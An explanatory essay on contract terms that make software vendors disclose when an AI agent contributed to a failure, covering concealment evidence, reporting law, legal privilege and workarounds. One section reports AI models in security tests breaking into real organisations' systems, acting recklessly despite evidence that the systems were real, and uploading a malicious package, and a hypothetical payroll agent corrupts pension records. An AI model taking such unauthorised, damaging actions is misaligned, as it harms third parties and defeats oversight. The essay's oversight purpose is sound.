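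Finally, the vendor may not know the cause. A heavy penalty for hiding what it knows can discourage a vendor from investigating, and its managers may prefer to conclude quickly that an engineer made a mistake. The contract should therefore penalise a failure to investigate as well as a false report. Some vendors already investigate routinely. Amazon says it has used a formal review called "Correction of Error" for more than two decades and reviews incidents whether or not they affect customers. A customer with an audit right could ask for the reviews of the services it uses.

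### Evidence that companies withhold bad news

No published study appears to have measured how often vendors conceal an AI agent's part in a failure. The closest evidence concerns cyberattacks on American listed companies. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks between 2010 and 2015 that companies disclosed with attacks that companies kept quiet until outsiders, such as customers or the hackers, revealed them (summarised in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

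Their sample had 276 incidents. Companies disclosed 143 promptly, withheld 47, and called the other 86 immaterial. When a company disclosed an attack itself, its shares fell by an average of 0.7% over the following month. When outsiders revealed an attack that the company had withheld, its shares fell by 3.6%. The three scholars conclude that companies hide the more damaging attacks, as the model above would predict.

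They also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before managers disclose an attack. If investors already suspect one, the share price reflects part of the damage, so the company gains less by staying silent. The researchers assumed that disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss managers would reveal, which makes that largest loss twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the 3.56% fall for withheld attacks suggests that managers tend to disclose once investors think there is about a 40% chance that an attack has happened.

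Part of the 3.6% fall may be punishment for the concealment, which weakens the comparison. Companies' own estimates also put the damage higher for withheld attacks (1.8% of market value) than for disclosed ones (0.6%), but they cover only 32 incidents, and the difference could be due to chance. The study cannot count attacks that nobody discovered, so 47 is a minimum.

The scholars think companies probably stay silent about attacks because they fear lawsuits, although the companies usually say that an attack was immaterial. On average, about ten financial analysts followed the companies that withheld news of attacks, and 14 followed those that disclosed them. With fewer outsiders watching, the companies that stayed silent had less reason to expect discovery.

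Clear legal duties seem to discourage companies from withholding information. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it if state law clearly required them to report it, and were inclined to trade where more depended on their own judgement. This supports a clear reporting duty only indirectly, because the finding is about trading. American listed companies have had to report a material cyberattack within four business days since December 2023, but each company still judges whether an attack is material.

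A failure by a vendor's agent is probably easier to hide than a cyberattack. Stolen card numbers turn up in fraud reports, and hackers sometimes boast. Nobody outside a payroll vendor has a similar reason to reveal that its agent changed how pension contributions are rounded. But a vendor has fewer customers than a listed company has investors, and those customers know its service better. If a bank's own records show that the vendor uses a coding agent, the bank will ask about the agent after every error, and the vendor's silence will look suspicious.

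### How Anthropic revised its explanation

Anthropic has published a much fuller account of failures by its own AI, though its first explanation was more favourable to its product than its second. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

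Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It found the three cases the next day, the earliest dating from April, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to a fault in the models' behaviour. Like Amazon, it sells the agent and first pointed to a configuration error.

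Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. The company admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It still thought that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, so its new explanation included both the configuration error and the models' behaviour.

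The second report also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic had missed it in its first search and found it in August while collecting files for METR, an independent organisation it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Under their agreement, METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

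Anthropic therefore found something while preparing for an outside investigator that its own review had missed, which is a good argument for auditing even vendors that mean to be honest. The six-week gap also shows why customers should not treat a vendor's first report as final. If Anthropic had stopped in July, its explanation would have been sincere but incomplete.

Anthropic's openness is weak evidence about other vendors. Its reputation rests partly on safety research, so candour harms it less than it would harm a payroll company, and it had reason to expect others to find out. One model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and on 4 August British government testers reported a separate incident, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The organisations the company notified were also victims of the tests, not paying customers.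 Candour still brought unwelcome publicity, as SecurityWeek began its coverage with Anthropic's concern about its model's "reckless behavior".

### Legal duties to report a failure

The main reporting duties that could apply to a bank's vendor come from different laws, and none expressly requires the vendor to tell its customer whether an AI agent was involved.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Cause required |
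|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, for major technology incidents | The financial firm to its supervisor | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it; update within 72 hours; final report within a month of the update | Yes, in the final report |
| General Data Protection Regulation, for personal data breaches | The vendor to its customer | Without undue delay | Not expressly |
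| US banking agencies' incident rule | The vendor to its bank customers | As soon as possible, if a disruption lasts or is likely to last four hours or more | No |

DORA requires the bank to report major incidents, but the bank depends on the vendor for the facts. The vendor must help with an incident, but if it tells the bank that an employee made a mistake, the bank will probably report that. The official form groups root causes into malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human error and external events, and has no separate group for AI agents. The December outage at AWS could be classed as a process failure, a system failure or a human error. The European authorities must publish an anonymised yearly summary of major incidents, but it is unlikely to show how many involved an agent unless they change the form.

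Few of these duties would apply to the payroll vendor's mistake. Wrong pension deductions do not affect the bank's critical services, so the incident would not be major under DORA. They probably do not breach data security either. If the agent had deleted the salary database instead, the vendor would have to tell the bank without undue delay, because losing personal data is a breach.

### Contract clauses on failures

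The bank therefore needs its own clauses for most failures.

**Notice of a failure**

> The Vendor shall tell the Customer within 24 hours of discovering an error or interruption in the Service, whether or not it knows the cause.

If a vendor must report a failure first and explain its cause later, it can no longer use the most common excuse for delaying the report, that it is still investigating. A vendor with thousands of customers may reasonably ask not to report trivial faults. The two sides can agree on which faults must be reported, such as any error that changes an employee's pay or any interruption longer than two hours.

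**Root-cause report**

> Within 10 working days, the Vendor shall send the Customer a written report on the cause. The report shall state whether an AI Agent or other AI tool made, proposed or approved any action that contributed to the failure, what permissions it had, and which person, if any, checked its work. The Vendor shall correct the report within five working days of learning that it is wrong or incomplete.

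The words "or other AI tool" and "proposed" cover cases like the March incident at Amazon, in which an engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. A clause limited to AI agents would not have covered that incident, because the tool changed nothing itself. The clause's last sentence would have required the kind of correction that Anthropic made voluntarily.

Vendors will object that "contributed" is too broad, and the objection will grow stronger as agents write more of the vendors' code. If an agent has worked on nearly every change, the vendor will nearly always report that AI was involved, and the bank will learn little from that. The details about permissions and checks will still be useful. If the cause is complicated, the bank can accept an interim report after 10 days, as long as the vendor says what it has not yet established.

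**Early disclosure**

> If the Vendor reports an AI Agent's part in a failure within these deadlines, and before the Customer learns of it from another source, the Customer shall not withhold fees or terminate because of that failure. The Vendor shall still correct the failure and compensate the Customer for its losses. This clause does not apply if the same cause leads to another failure within 12 months.

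The bank gives up little under this clause, since the fee reduction is small and a threat to leave mid-contract is seldom credible. The vendor therefore gains little, and most of the harm it risks by disclosing the cause comes from its other customers. The clause would work better if a group of customers offered the same terms, but they could not promise leniency on behalf of a regulator or an employee who sues.

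The evidence that leniency works comes from other fields. Competition authorities often waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. After the US made this automatic in 1993 for companies that came forward before an investigation, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. The payroll vendor has no such partner, although its engineers and the company that supplies its coding tool may know enough to disclose the cause first.

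American aviation is a closer comparison in one respect, because its reporting programme deals with honest mistakes. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and the programme has collected well over a million reports since 1976. This is good evidence that people will report errors if it is safe, but weaker evidence about companies, which face claims for damages as well as penalties. A payroll vendor's lawyers may advise it to give up the leniency and keep its investigation under legal privilege, which lets it withhold certain documents prepared with lawyers from an opponent.

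## Confidentiality, legal privilege and security as limits on disclosure

A vendor that withholds the cause of a failure will usually cite other customers' data, its trade secrets, the security of its systems or the risk of a lawsuit. Each can be a good reason, but a vendor with something to hide can give the same ones. Vendors may give several at once, so the bank should ask which reason applies to which record. The need to black out a name, for example, seldom justifies withholding the whole log.

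### Other customers' data, trade secrets and security

A full log of the payroll agent's work may show another company's salaries. Data protection law and the vendor's other contracts stop the vendor from passing these on, and the bank would want the same protection for its own staff. This confidentiality objection is much weaker for the short record of each change that the sample clause on logs requires. An American court dealt with a similar problem in 2021, after hackers attacked the law firm Clark Hill. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Cyberattacks Privileged Information* (2021), the firm could protect its clients' identities but still had to hand over the material.

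EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing it to an auditor who has promised confidentiality does not end that protection. A trade secret therefore justifies conditions on access more often than a refusal. If the vendor has spent a year developing its tests for AI-written payroll code, it can fairly reject an auditor who also advises a competitor. But an instruction such as "do not edit the tax tables" or the name of a model that anyone can rent has no commercial value. The bank can ask only for the lines of the agent's instructions that limit what the agent may do.

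Security is a good reason for a vendor not to send customers copies of an agent's permissions and instructions. A list of the permissions would help an attacker choose a target, and someone who knows the instructions can more easily write a message that gets around them. If 500 customers each kept a copy, the vendor would depend on the security of all 500. This reason is less convincing if the vendor also refuses to show customers the list on its own screen, or if it has already fixed the weakness that a copy would reveal.

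### What American banks could not get from cloud companies

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services*, published in early 2023 and based partly on interviews with banks and cloud companies, gives the best account of both sides of this dispute. Several financial firms wanted to know more about subcontractors, the links between a provider's own systems, and the results of its security and resilience tests. They also wanted real-time updates during incidents and reports afterwards explaining what had failed. Some had not known how many data centres they relied on until something went wrong at the provider.

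The cloud companies replied that they limit physical access and withhold sensitive information to protect their infrastructure. Many customers share the same systems, and the companies said that intensive visits were hard to accommodate at scale without weakening security. Some also doubted that repeated inspections of data centres gave customers much more assurance. The Treasury did not take a side, and concluded that the interests of customers and cloud companies needed a better balance.

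The companies' argument is much stronger against visits than against after-action reports. A provider can send one report to thousands of customers without letting anyone into its buildings. The report might describe a weakness that still exists, but that justifies only delaying the report or removing technical details.

Some American firms also thought audit rights were harder to get in the US than in Europe, where regulators' guidelines require banks to obtain them. If they were right, the refusals had as much to do with bargaining power as with security, since a visit from a European bank is no safer than one from an American bank. The interviews do not show how often providers refused requests. Early adopters and large-scale cloud users were often the most satisfied.

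### How legal privilege works after an incident

Litigation is the hardest of the four reasons for a customer to answer, because the vendor's lawyers may be right that disclosure will cost the vendor money. In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications with a lawyer to get or give legal advice, including those with experts who help the lawyer give it. Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

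To get these protections, a company has its law firm hire the investigators after an incident. The contract describes their work as help with legal advice, and they report to the lawyers, who control who else sees the findings. The lawyers also decide whether the investigators write anything down. An opponent may obtain a full report if the protections fail, so many lawyers prefer a short summary, a phone call or no report at all.

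In *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues studied how this affects investigations of cyberattacks by interviewing 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 investigators and 16 people from insurance companies. Most of the lawyers who answered detailed questions about their methods discouraged formal reports or written advice on fixing the problem. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

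Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, give more detail on 23 of the lawyers. About half said they normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. When investigators did write a report, the lawyers usually helped word it. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to state that a server was vulnerable.

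Business customers of a company hit by a cyberattack also learn less. Schwarcz and colleagues describe a common approach in which lawyers limit what these customers are told to occasional oral updates with a few facts. The vendor's lawyers see each customer as a potential plaintiff, even though the customer may need to know the cause of the attack to protect its own systems.

The two papers share three authors and many of the same quotations, so they count as one study. The interviews show how lawyers work but not how common each practice is, and they mostly describe the US. They also don't cover failures caused by AI agents, which may lead to fewer lawsuits than thefts of personal data. Schwarcz and colleagues note that even most cyberattacks never lead to a court case. They suggest that some specialist law firms overstate the risk of lawsuits, which helps those firms keep control of investigations.

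### Reports that courts ordered companies to hand over

Hiring the investigator through a lawyer often fails to protect the report. In the best-known example, the American bank Capital One confirmed a data breach in July 2019. It already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to investigate incidents and report on them. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services, but with Mandiant reporting to the lawyers.

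In June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank could not show that the report would have been substantially different without the threat of a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with its regulators, its auditor and dozens of employees. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), by the law firm that had advised Capital One, recommends paying investigators from the legal budget, limiting who sees the report and leaving out advice on repairs.

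In a 2023 case against the hospitality company McMenamins, the judge read the investigators' reports privately before ordering the company to produce them, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Leonard v. McMenamins*. Greenwald (2025), in *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*, counted nine orders to disclose such material in the 12 cases since 2015 that he discussed. These disputes all reached a judge, so the proportion is weak evidence about the many reports that nobody contested.

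Australian courts ask whether legal advice was the "dominant purpose" of a document. In March 2026, the health insurer Medibank failed this test for three Deloitte reports on a 2022 cyberattack, including a root-cause analysis. The contract with Deloitte described legal help as the dominant purpose, but Medibank had told investors that it wanted to learn from the attack, and its regulator, APRA, had suggested that the review cover the root cause. In *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia refused the company permission to appeal. Medibank did keep some narrower reports private, including ones about negotiations with the attackers, according to Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025).

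In October 2025, a US federal appeals court protected lawyer-led internal investigations for the energy company FirstEnergy from disclosure. The protection applied even if the company also used the material for business purposes, according to Debevoise's *Sixth Circuit Finds Privilege Applicable to Internal Investigation* (2025). The case did not involve a cyberattack, and the decision binds federal courts in only four states, but vendors' lawyers will cite it.

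These rulings are of limited help to a vendor's customer because they benefit people who sue, and after a long wait. The order against Capital One came 11 months after the bank confirmed the breach, and the Medibank ruling came more than three years after the attack. The rulings also gave lawyers a reason to put less in writing. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of investigations had produced a written report before the Capital One decision, and that more than 75% now produced none.

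The bank's better argument is that privilege covers documents and conversations, not the facts they describe. The payroll vendor's logs existed before any lawyer became involved, and a contract can require the vendor to explain a failure whether or not it also commissions a confidential report. Routine reviews, such as those Amazon says it carries out even when customers notice nothing, would be especially hard to protect under the Capital One test. A vendor that claims privilege over its logs as well as its lawyers' report is probably using privilege as a pretext to withhold information.

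A vendor may still have good reason to be careful about what it sends a customer. In a 2023 American case, the court held that a company had lost protection for its full investigation report by giving a short summary of the investigation to others who might sue it, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *How 'FirstEnergy' Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026). The bank may well claim compensation from the payroll vendor, so a court could also treat the bank as a party that might sue.

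### The model provider's confidentiality terms

Sometimes the payroll vendor is willing to answer but has promised another company that it will not. The standard terms of model providers and software companies usually include a confidentiality clause, which covers non-public technical and business information and lets the vendor share it only with staff and advisers who need it. The clause normally makes an exception for disclosures required by law, but that exception probably does not cover disclosures under an audit right that the vendor granted by contract.

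The model provider may explain in a private support message that a change it made caused the agent's mistake. The vendor would then know the cause but might not be allowed to tell the bank. The same confidentiality clause may cover the provider's security reports and test results. It should not normally cover the instructions the vendor wrote for its agent or the code the agent produced, because business terms usually leave these with the vendor.

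Other information never reaches the vendor. Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, and the company that rents out the coding tool may hide its standing instructions. The vendor therefore cannot disclose this information, even if its contract with the bank promises broad access.

The bank should ask to see the clause that the vendor says prevents it from answering. Many providers publish their standard terms, so the bank can check whether the vendor is reading them too broadly. The vendor can ask the provider for written consent to disclose, or the bank can sign the provider's confidentiality agreement and receive the document directly. This takes little effort if the provider already has a process for such requests, but a provider with many thousands of business customers may ignore a payroll company's email. The best time to ask is before the vendor signs with the provider,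 although a small vendor will probably have to accept the standard terms.

### Workarounds and what they cost

In a reading room, which can be a physical room or a supervised video call, the auditors can see records but cannot take copies. This suits permissions lists and trade secrets. At the €2,500 a day implied by the earlier audit budget, three days of a specialist's time would cost €7,500. The auditors cannot load the records into their own software, so they may miss patterns across thousands of changes unless the vendor runs their searches for them. A reading room also gives the vendor little protection in litigation, since the auditors can still tell the bank's lawyers what they saw.

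Redacted logs work best when a customer is investigating a single failure. At two minutes a record, the vendor could remove other customers' details from 40 records in 80 minutes, but 3,000 records would take 100 hours. Redaction also interferes with tamper-evident logs. If the log stores one hash for each record, a record with a customer's name removed no longer matches its hash, so the check cannot distinguish redaction from tampering.

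The vendor can avoid this by hashing each field separately and then hashing the list of results. To hide a name, it gives the auditors that field's hash instead, and they can still verify the rest of the record. It should add a random number to each field before hashing it, because otherwise the auditors could hash the names of likely customers until one matched. The vendor has to build this into the log before a failure happens.

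A neutral expert can read everything and report only conclusions. In lawsuits over a data breach at the telecommunications company AT&T, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2024) proposed appointing Craig Ball, a lawyer and forensic examiner, as "special master" for disputes over electronic records. Under the proposed terms, showing Ball privileged material would not end its protection. The court later appointed him in *Case Management Order #7*.

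If a bank and a vendor hire their own expert, they have no such order, so an outsider could still argue that the vendor had given up its privilege. The two sides should choose the expert jointly and agree on the questions beforehand, such as whether an agent made the change and whether anyone reviewed it. The bank then has to trust answers it cannot check, and four days of the expert's time might cost €10,000.

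The vendor can also run two investigations, one to establish the facts and one to help its lawyers. Greenwald found that the companies that kept their reports private had separated the two. The investigations have to be truly separate. In the Clark Hill case, the firm claimed to have run two, but there was no evidence that one of the investigators had done any work on the incident. Running both costs more and can keep useful findings from the engineers. The credit bureau Experian kept its lawyers' report from the staff repairing its systems, according to The Circuit Rider's *Cyber Breach Response*.

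None of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed used two investigations as a strategy, mainly because of the cost. The law firm McGuireWoods also considers two full investigations unrealistic and suggests a single report with "just the facts". However, one lawyer in the study already wrote a separate factual report when data protection law required a company to document a breach.

Contracts can force the same separation. Card companies' rules require a business that loses card data to let an approved investigator examine the breach and share the results with the industry. After hackers attacked the retailer Target in 2013, it accepted that claimants could see the investigation done under those rules, but it successfully protected a separate one done for its lawyers. The root-cause clause in the payroll contract could work similarly, because a vendor that owes the bank a report after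 every serious failure can hardly argue that the report exists only because of a lawsuit.

Finally, the vendor can disclose the cause to a supervisor, which can act on it without publishing it. This works where the supervisor has real power. A state insurance regulator told Schwarcz and colleagues that it could usually obtain information about breaches at insurers because it could threaten their licences, while another regulator had almost stopped asking for reports. Supervisors can also lose in court. In February 2026 the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the securities regulator's attempt to have an insurer's report declared not privileged (*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited*, 2026). The payroll vendor has no financial licence to lose, and a supervisor that learned the cause might not pass it on to the bank.

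### After the payroll agent corrupts records

Suppose the payroll vendor's agent reorganises its database and assigns the wrong pension scheme to 600 of the bank's employees and 3,000 people at other companies. The vendor discovers the error on Monday. By Wednesday its lawyers have hired an investigator and told the engineers to put nothing in writing. When the bank asks for the logs, the vendor replies that they contain other customers' data and sensitive security details, and that its investigation is privileged.

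The bank cannot wait for that investigation to end. An accidental change to personal data can count as a breach under European law. If this change puts employees at risk, the bank has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the data protection authority. The bank needs the list of affected employees at once, and a privileged investigation is no reason to withhold it.

A separate factual report is the most practical way to disclose the cause, because the contract already requires one within 10 working days. The vendor's lawyers can keep their own analysis confidential.

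| In the report to the bank | In the lawyers' analysis |
|---|---|
| The agent made the change at 22:40, using its own account | Whether the vendor broke the contract |
| An engineer approved it after 40 seconds | Whether the engineer was negligent |
| No test compared employees' schemes before and after | Whether a careful vendor would have had such a test |
| The change affected 600 of the bank's employees | How much the vendor expects to pay in compensation |

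The vendor can state the total number of people affected without naming its other customers, and describe the relevant permissions without listing the rest. Having two engineers prepare this account over two days and a lawyer check it might cost the vendor €5,000. If its logs are good, the vendor does not need a full second investigation, which would cost far more.

The vendor's lawyers will probably shorten the report, since claimants may be able to use it in court. They may keep the statement that an engineer approved the change but remove the 40 seconds between the change and its approval. The bank can limit such editing by listing in the contract the facts the report must include, including the time between a change and its approval. It can also compare the report with its own employees' records, and ask an auditor to inspect that evening's logs on the two working days' notice that applies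 after an error.

The vendor's lawyers are also likely to resist disclosing recommendations, because a list of improvements suggests that the vendor should have made them earlier. The bank does not need the list, because it can ask the vendor to report each improvement once it is in place, such as having an engineer approve every change to the pension tables. An auditor can then check each report.
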